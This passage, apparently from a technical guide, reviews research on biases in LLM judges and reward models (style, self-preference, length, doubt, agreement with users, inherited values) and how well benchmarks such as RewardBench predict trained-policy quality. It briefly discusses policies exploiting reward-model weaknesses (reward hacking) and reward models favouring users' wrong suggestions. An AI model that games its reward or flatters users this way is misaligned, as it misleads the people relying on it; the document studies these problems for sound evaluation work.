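| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |

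The combined remedy helped three judges and made little difference to the other two. On LLMBar, swapping lowered agreement for every judge because ties replaced some correct verdicts. That may matter less in training, where a tie withholds a signal but doesn't reward the wrong answer. Having the judges reason first reduced Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge. Soumik also recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, which a short script can do.

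Because GRPO can exaggerate small differences between scores, even a slight style bias matters in training. If a judge finds four answers about the missed curfew equally good but gives 0.75 to the two with bullet points and 0.70 to the two in plain prose, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong answers to a sum. The update favours bullet points, and further training can strengthen the habit.

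### Whether judges favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote itself. It is difficult to measure because a strong model may pick its own answer simply because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then calculated

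$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}}$$

$\rho$ is the share of equal pairs in which a judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is the share in which it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open model, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the opposite direction, at −0.229. Of the twenty models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' and three showed no significant bias either way. Better models were not consistently fairer. Two 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored +0.090 and +0.124. These scores are relevant to pipelines like Olmo 3 that use a Qwen3 judge, although Yang and colleagues did not test the version Olmo 3 uses.

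The baseline doesn't rule out every other explanation. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would choose its own answers unusually often, even if it couldn't recognise those answers as its own. Yang and colleagues also note that they could not fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by models in the same family.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then all ten rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average ratings. But the difference fell to almost zero (+0.003) once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges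 that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

A bias returned when Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, and the actual author made no significant difference. All ten judges showed the effect. For most of them, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled rating and the "other" label lowered them. In a follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

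The obvious precaution is to leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, as Olmo 3's developers did. A system that has a model review its own draft, as the Community Models chatbots did, may unintentionally tell the model that it wrote the draft.

For judges that still favour their own work, Yang and colleagues replaced the overall verdict with the majority of five separate choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, and by 69.9% in LongCat. Asking the judge to reason first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse, although it had reduced style bias in Soumik's tests.

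### How reward models treat length, doubt and agreement

An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, so there is no order of answers to swap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out that five of the nine tests in a well-known catalogue of judge biases don't apply to such models for this reason. Other tests do apply, and some need only a script. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks in each answer, and these counts can be compared with the rewards.

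Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from Ai2. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one in a short version (171 words on average) and a padded version (477 words). An older reward model scored padded answers higher. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A good answer about parole may have to cover a lawyer, a deadline and a helpline, so penalizing length could be as harmful as rewarding it.

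A bias against doubt may matter even more to Second Life Project. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant wrong one. When the correct answer contained the phrase, their accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot that doesn't know the man's release conditions should say it is unsure whether he has 24 hours to report, but these reward models would tend to mark it down for doing so.

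The models also rewarded agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave their highest score to the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with the best Skywork model at the low end and Ai2's model at 58%.

Rewards also varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better results when the policy and the reward model came from the same lineage.

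Fein and colleagues' remedy works inside the reward model. Just before the final layer produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They average these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then remove that direction from every new answer:

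$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If $h$ were just (3, 4) and $p$ were (1, 0), $h'$ would be (0, 4). The final layer would then score the answer without the first number.

In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five models each chose the best of 64 answers to ordinary prompts, the average strength of that correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Removing the directions for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method needs little data, as the test on ordinary prompts used 293 of them to find the direction. But it has to suit the model. At the same strength, a related correction raised the link between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model and cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. *BiasReducer* (2026), another method for correcting existing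 reward models, raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions by removing a direction without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had more success by making the unwanted behaviour an explicit criterion. It builds the reward from rubric items, so developers can see how much each one contributes and penalise the unwanted behaviour. The test presented the same text after the user had said they either liked or disliked it. With a strong enough penalty, the difference in scores between the two cases fell below that of the comparison models, though it did not disappear.

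### "Freedom" and "Love"

A reward model starts out as a language model and may keep some of that model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used *exhaustive token search*, in which they asked a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the results. The search involves no sampling, so it is certain to find the highest-scoring token.

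An earlier study by some of the same researchers used this search on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". To test whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists had sorted by the values they express. *Agency* words concern individual goals ("success", "ability"), and *communion* words concern relationships ("family", "friendship"). The researchers asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the ten models ranked 263 of these words.

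For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it would if the rankings reflected values. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is conventionally a medium effect. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 that expressed communion and none that expressed agency, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models. The two families still have a lot in common. Both score "Love" highly, and they differ mostly in how highly they score "Freedom".

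The models also differed on a second word list. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, this pattern clearly reversed only for care, so the evidence for the other four categories is weaker.

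The researchers then looked for the source of the difference. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, also works in reverse. For any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

so the difference between two language models can itself be read as a reward. This ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. In the implied reward that turns a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, at +0.50. "Love" came second from last, at −0.39, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models,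 and the gap generally grew with model size. The ranking of agency and communion words also differed in the pretrained versions, before any training on preferences.

### Whether preference data removes the difference

The ten reward models came from several developers, so they differed in training as well as in base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same data and settings for both. They later added Qwen2.5 (3 billion). The last row of the table describes two existing reward models by another team.

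| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed, then stopped narrowing |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, in a design that preserves the base model's ability to write | More than 630,000 | Large |

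In the run with 77,000 pairs, the two models moved towards each other during the first third of training and then stayed about the same distance apart. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Roughly 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to bring Llama and Gemma close together. Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and if anything its distance from the others seemed to widen in the 77,000-pair run. The models in the last row kept the part of the network that writes text, and their training discouraged changes to it, which may have preserved the base model's values too. Christian and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this design.

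One-word answers are a narrow test because people who ask a chatbot for advice expect longer replies. A reward model that scores "Freedom" highly may still score a paragraph of advice about parole on its merits. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, which are also very short. Models divide text into tokens differently, which complicates comparisons between families. The training runs used only small models and tracked just two values. The researchers did not train policies with these rewards, so they have not shown that a chatbot trained with a Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice. The results do show that two reward models trained on the same preferences can rank values differently, and that the difference comes from their base models.

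### Political, demographic and cultural leanings

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with opinion surveys. Elle scored every option of each multiple-choice question, converted the rewards into a distribution with a softmax, and measured how close that distribution was to the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The closeness itself is hard to interpret, because a reward model whose scores all lie near each other will appear evenly divided on everything. The ranking of the groups by closeness is more informative, and it was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the South with less formal education.

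The same reward models differed in their use of stereotypes. Some preferred a stereotyped answer even when the question gave no basis for one, while others preferred a response that the answer was unknown. All performed worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups. Elle also tried three ways of telling the model which group to represent, such as "Answer as if you were female". These had very little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, before there were reward models trained to read principles, which may respond better. Still, adding "score this as a member of Second Life Project would" to the prompt of an ordinary reward model is unlikely to change much.

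Judges have political leanings too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, chosen for their different political positions. They scored a clearly left-leaning control text, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The judges strongly penalised the right-leaning text and did not place the balanced one at the centre of the scale. They also agreed closely with each other (0.84 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between judges may therefore only reflect a shared leaning, which is also a problem for ensembles of judges.

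Language can also change the score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that most of the reward models it tested scored cultural content with low consistency across languages. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while models built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The researchers suspect that the mix of languages in pretraining explains this. The Sri Lankan journalists in Community Models wanted answers in Sinhala, Tamil and English, so they would need to check that the same advice gets a similar score in all three.

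### What a few thousand labels can change

A hundred members could label 2,500 pairs, which is less than a fifth of the smallest amount Christian and colleagues tested, and even that smallest amount left a difference between base models. A community that trains a reward model from a general language model should therefore expect it to inherit many of the language model's values, especially on questions the community's labels don't cover.

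The comparison may be too pessimistic for the questions the labels do cover. The pairs in those experiments were about everyday requests, and few would have set agency against communion. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with varied answers suggest that a reward model learns more about a value from pairs written to differ only on that value. A few thousand pairs about curfews and searches could plausibly train a reward model to prefer legal advice on those topics, while barely changing how it scores answers about, say, family conflict after release. None of these studies measured how many targeted pairs this would take.

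Starting from a finished reward model has a similar drawback, because the group inherits whatever the base model contributed and the preferences in the training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, that data is 26 million preference pairs, which hardly any of the group's members helped to label.

One way to find inherited values is to train two small reward models on the same labels, one from Llama and one from Gemma or Qwen, and have both score several hundred new answers. Where their rankings differ, the labels probably don't determine which answer is better, so members could label those pairs next. Suppose one answer tells the man that he has a right to get advice before he speaks to anyone, and another tells him that honesty will protect his relationship with his parole officer. This pair contrasts something like agency with something like communion, so the two reward models might well rank it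 differently. Where the rankings match, members still need to check a sample, because the base models may share a bias.

Another option is to limit what the labels determine. *From Constitutions to Control* expresses the reward as a weighted sum of rubric items and uses the labels only to set the weights. It also suggests fixing the sign of each weight, so that the data can change how much legal caution counts but can't make the reward penalize it. Biases that no item represents are then less likely to enter through the labels. However, a language model still scores each item, so the reward depends on how that model interprets it.

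### A charter in the hands of a judge

A judge needs no labels, but its interpretation of the charter depends on what it learned in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that this limits the transparency of written principles. Anyone can read them, but their effect in a particular system presumably depends on the pretraining data in some complicated way.

"Always prioritizing legal counsel over parole officer contact" could cover only cases where the user may have broken a condition, or it could cover every contact, so that a man asking what time to arrive for his monthly appointment would be told to consult a lawyer first. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested this kind of difference on rules from a constitution. For many of the rules, at least one judge model disagreed with the rest about whether an answer complied. Whether a model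 read a rule broadly or narrowly depended on both the model and the rule, so a group can't choose one "strict" judge for its whole charter. Telling the judges how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measured how much of the disagreement is noise. When one model applied the same principles repeatedly, it agreed with itself 87.0% of the time on whether a principle was relevant to a pair of answers, and 80.5% of the time on which answer the principle favoured. Different models, using principles revised to be clearer, agreed 80.9% and 73.0% of the time. So a single judge is fairly inconsistent, and agreement between different judges is six to eight points lower still. A community that changes its judge, or whose provider updates the model, should treat the new judge as a change to its charter and rescore a fixed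 set of answers.

A judge's agreement with members' verdicts can also mislead. Pan and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with a person even when the rubric doesn't determine a winner. Both have then made the same choice where the rubric left it open, and the rubric doesn't ensure that they will agree next time.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends adding decided cases to the written principles, much as courts rely on precedent. Members of Second Life Project could begin with the man whose deadline runs out on a Saturday when no lawyer answers. They would record what he should be told and why, then add the monthly appointment as a case where the principle doesn't apply. The judge would receive these decisions with the charter. Members could hold back some decided cases and check whether the judge reaches the same results.

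## Benchmarks for reward models and what they predict

A *benchmark* is a larger version of testing a judge on decided cases it hasn't seen. Its makers publish a fixed set of prompts and answers and specify the best answer to each prompt. Anyone can have a reward model score the answers and count how often it scores the best one highest. This takes far less compute than training a policy with the reward model and testing the policy. But a group choosing a reward model needs to know whether a higher count leads to a better policy, and whether the makers' idea of the best answer reflects the group's own values.

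### One right answer among four

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. Developers had previously tested reward models on held-out preference data, where accuracy could not rise much above 60% to 70% because annotators disagreed with each other. Lambert and colleagues instead looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The best of more than 80 models scored 89.0.

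Its successor, RewardBench 2, is harder. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right one highest, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that picks the right answer in 90% of two-way comparisons would rank it above all three wrong ones only about 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

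The table shows how two models scored in the six domains. One is the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama, which had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' comparison, and the other is Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the right answer apart | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
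| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses a request that the makers' rubric says to refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
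| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 4.0, "green" 3.5 and "grey" 1.0. Both correct answers score above the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "grey" (2.5) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.5). If the scores were 6.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the order would still be correct, but the reward model would lose marks because the gap between the two correct answers (4.0) would be much larger than the gap between "green" and "grey" (0.5). A policy trained on those scores would learn mainly to say "red". Training could similarly favor one of two equally good pieces of advice about parole, such as calling a legal aid clinic and calling a public defender.

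Some judges, such as the one in *Open Rubric System*, have since scored higher. But averages can hide large differences between domains. On the same test, the rubric-based judge in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) outscored the Skywork model on precise instruction following (81.9 to 64.1) but scored much lower on safety (72.4 to 96.7). The paper attributes Skywork's lead on safety to a dedicated set of safety preferences in that model's training data. Published averages also don't always cover the same questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside another 500 prompts for developing its method, so its scores come from the remaining 1,263.

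### What the scores predict

Malik and colleagues first compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-N results. A small model, the supervised version of Ai2's Tulu 3, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and conversation. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-N.

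The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. The table shows five of the runs, where "Both" marks reward models trained on a public set of 80,000 Skywork pairs and about 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
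|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs, overtrained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork pairs | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu pairs with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Benchmark scores were enough to identify a very bad reward model, such as the one trained on flipped labels, but not to rank the decent ones.

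The fourth row shows the *lineage effect*. This reward model had the same training data and settings as the one in the first row but was built on a different model. It scored five points higher on the benchmark and was the best of the 17 at best-of-N, yet it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the other. This happened even though Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their post-training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

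They do not establish why this happens. On 977 prompts, they confirmed that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model higher than other reward models do, which may be a factor. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the effect also depends on the setup.

The third row shows a similar problem with training data. A reward model trained only on Skywork pairs did worse when the policy was trained on Tulu prompts. This suggests that a community should label answers to the same kinds of questions the policy will be trained on.

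Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe rather than use the finished model. A group training Olmo 3, for example, would use that model's preference data and settings to train a reward model from its own Olmo 3 policy. This is difficult with the top-scoring Skywork model because its training pairs may not be available. The two sets of pairs in the table are public. Combining them gave a higher benchmark average than either set alone for every base model Malik and colleagues tried.

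### What people thought of the trained models

The PPO results above come from automated tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained models instead. Nine leading reward models each labelled the same 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of labels to train a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

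The best copy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the untrained model, at 1172 to 1176, but those differences are within the margin of error. Among these nine reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce copies that people rated lower.

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 human votes and answers that programs can check. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and a reward model's result in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. A group with five principles should therefore check the reward model's accuracy on each one and worry most about the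 lowest. The evidence is limited to nine reward models and one base model, and DPO does not let the policy search for new answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Later work also found that a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of how good the trained policy will be. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the performance of the policies they trained. On one of the benchmarks, also checking the reasons raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.95. For example, if the better answer recommends a lawyer and a reward model picks it because it is longer, the verdict counts as correct on the benchmark,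 but the policy will learn to write longer answers.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured these distances with the *reward variance*, which is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt:

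$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

For example, one reward model might score four answers about the missed curfew, ordered from worst to best, at 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000125. Another might score them at 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.0875, 700 times as large. If training subtracts only the mean, as Olmo 3 does, the best answer's advantage is 0.015 with the more accurate reward model and 0.45 with the less accurate one. Standard GRPO would largely remove this difference but also amplify any noise.

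Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. Making the reward variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to increases in the answers' true quality as well as in the reward used for training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

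The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used another reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They made one perfectly accurate reward by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. It improved the policy more slowly than rewards that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's answers correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.40 for accuracy, and 0.94 for the average of the two. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the researchers deliberately included the perfectly accurate but slow reward. Accuracy still matters, because in longer training, improvement with the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse. It matters most in best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close its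 scores are.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If Second Life Project's starting policy tells every user to ring the parole officer, even an excellent reward model will give the policy's answers similar scores, and the policy will have little to learn from. The same reward model could work well for a policy that sometimes recommends a lawyer. This is another reason no single ranking of reward models can be right for every project.

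Some mistakes in a reward also do more damage than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is below the policy's current average and the answer isn't among the best. A mistake can even help, for example when the policy often gives a mediocre answer that mentions a lawyer as an afterthought and rarely gives a good one. An accurate reward gives the mediocre answer partial credit, and training can stall while the policy writes it more often. Scoring it too low avoids this. The same argument applies to rubrics that give partial credit. In tasks with verifiable rewards, Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can slow learning when the policy is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones. When they weighted ranking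 errors by how much harm each was likely to do, accuracy usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly.

### How little general benchmarks cover values

Most of RewardBench 2 does not test values, because its makers wanted answers that are right or wrong regardless of opinion. The safety subset comes closest. Malik and colleagues based it on an existing classification of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, but excluded the categories that people argue about, including subjective matters, requests that treat the model as human, and questions that lack necessary details. They also checked all 450 examples by hand.

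Even this cautious selection contains value judgements. In one published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer counted as correct is a refusal that mentions infection and scarring. Someone who expects the user to go ahead anyway might prefer an answer about sterile needles. The Skywork model's safety score of 96.7 shows that it agrees closely with the benchmark's makers about when to refuse, but it doesn't show how the model would score advice to ring a lawyer before a parole officer. The benchmark also leaves out questions with missing details, such as whether the man has a reporting deadline.

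### Testing for one person's preferences

Two benchmarks from 2026 concern differences between people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. For meeting the user's wishes, human raters gave the first answer about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

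The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases depending on the subject, where guessing would score 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 scored 67% to 72%. When Gemini also received the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The models could therefore apply a person's wishes when they were written down, but often failed to infer them from the question alone. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made most reward models worse, while training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of criteria usually helped. For a community, these results support giving a judge the charter and specific criteria rather than old conversations.

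The pairs differ in more than personal preference. Raters also found the rejected answers less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A simple program that looked only at how often each answer used words like "the" and "of" could pick the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone cannot solve the benchmark, and rewording all the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy, but 65% is not far below what many of those models achieved.

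Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, and to train that model with PPO. A judge that had each user's list scored the results from 0 to 1. The untrained model averaged 0.14. The accuracy column shows the average across the three subjects.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
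| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier sets of personal preferences had lower correlations, at 0.09 for best-of-N and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. With only six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance, though Ma and colleagues describe their correlation as strong. The PPO correlation also depends heavily on the reward model in the last row, which did little better than guessing on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy. Without that model, the correlation would be 0.90. Two of the six reward models left the policy worse than before training, even though both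 chose the preferred answer about two-thirds of the time on the benchmark.

### Testing for a community's preferences

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 test items built from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model reads a profile of the community, a post and about four replies, then predicts which reply the community preferred, as estimated from its votes. In other tasks, the model predicts how opinion divided, writes a reply in the community's style, or identifies which community produced a given pattern of votes.

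The best of 17 language models, DeepSeek-V3, identified the preferred reply 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Several models could identify the community from its votes more than 80% of the time, so recognising a group seems much easier than predicting its choices. Predictions were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers, and a project with a hundred members would be among the smallest. More detailed profiles helped, and raw conversations worked better than a summary. This differs from Ma and colleagues' result with past questions, perhaps because a community's conversations, unlike a user's past questions, show how members responded.

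Votes on Reddit are an imperfect record of values, since people also vote for jokes and for replies that appeared early. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Lin and Wei tested them as language models and did not use them as rewards, so CommunityBench, unlike the other benchmarks, has no figure for how well its scores correlate with reinforcement learning results.

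### A test that a group could build

A community that wants to know whether a reward model reflects its principles will have to write its own test. The test should start with questions that members really ask, and those questions should be kept out of training. Some members should also label only the test. In a community of 100, for example, 80 could label the training pairs and the other 20 the test. Otherwise a high score might mean that the reward model has learned the habits of particular labellers. The 20 should include people from every bloc of opinion.

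The two answers in a pair should differ only in the value at stake. For the principle about legal counsel, one answer could read "Ring a lawyer first, then your parole officer" and the other "Ring your parole officer first, then a lawyer". They have the same words, length and tone, so a reward model can't choose between them on style.

But the keyword script that failed as a reward would get this pair right, because it checks whether "lawyer" comes before "parole officer". The group should run that script on the whole test, along with one that always picks the longer answer. If either scores well above 50%, the test needs more varied pairs. Some could mention a legal aid clinic instead of a lawyer, and in others the better advice could be less polished. The test also needs questions to which the principle doesn't apply. If the man asks what time to arrive for a monthly appointment, for example,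 sending him to a lawyer first is the wrong answer.

Contested cases need separate scoring. If members split 60–40 over whether to wait for a lawyer or report within 24 hours, even a reward model that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen member only 60% of the time. The group can instead compare the share of members predicted to prefer each option with the actual share. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 95% for the majority's choice would overstate agreement by 35 percentage points.

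Suppose the group writes 200 uncontested pairs and a reward model gets 150 right, or 75%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{200}}\approx 0.031$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%. Halving the margin would take 800 pairs. If the 200 pairs cover five principles equally, each principle has only 40, and the margin for each is about 13 points. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of the curfew question provide less information than ten different questions.

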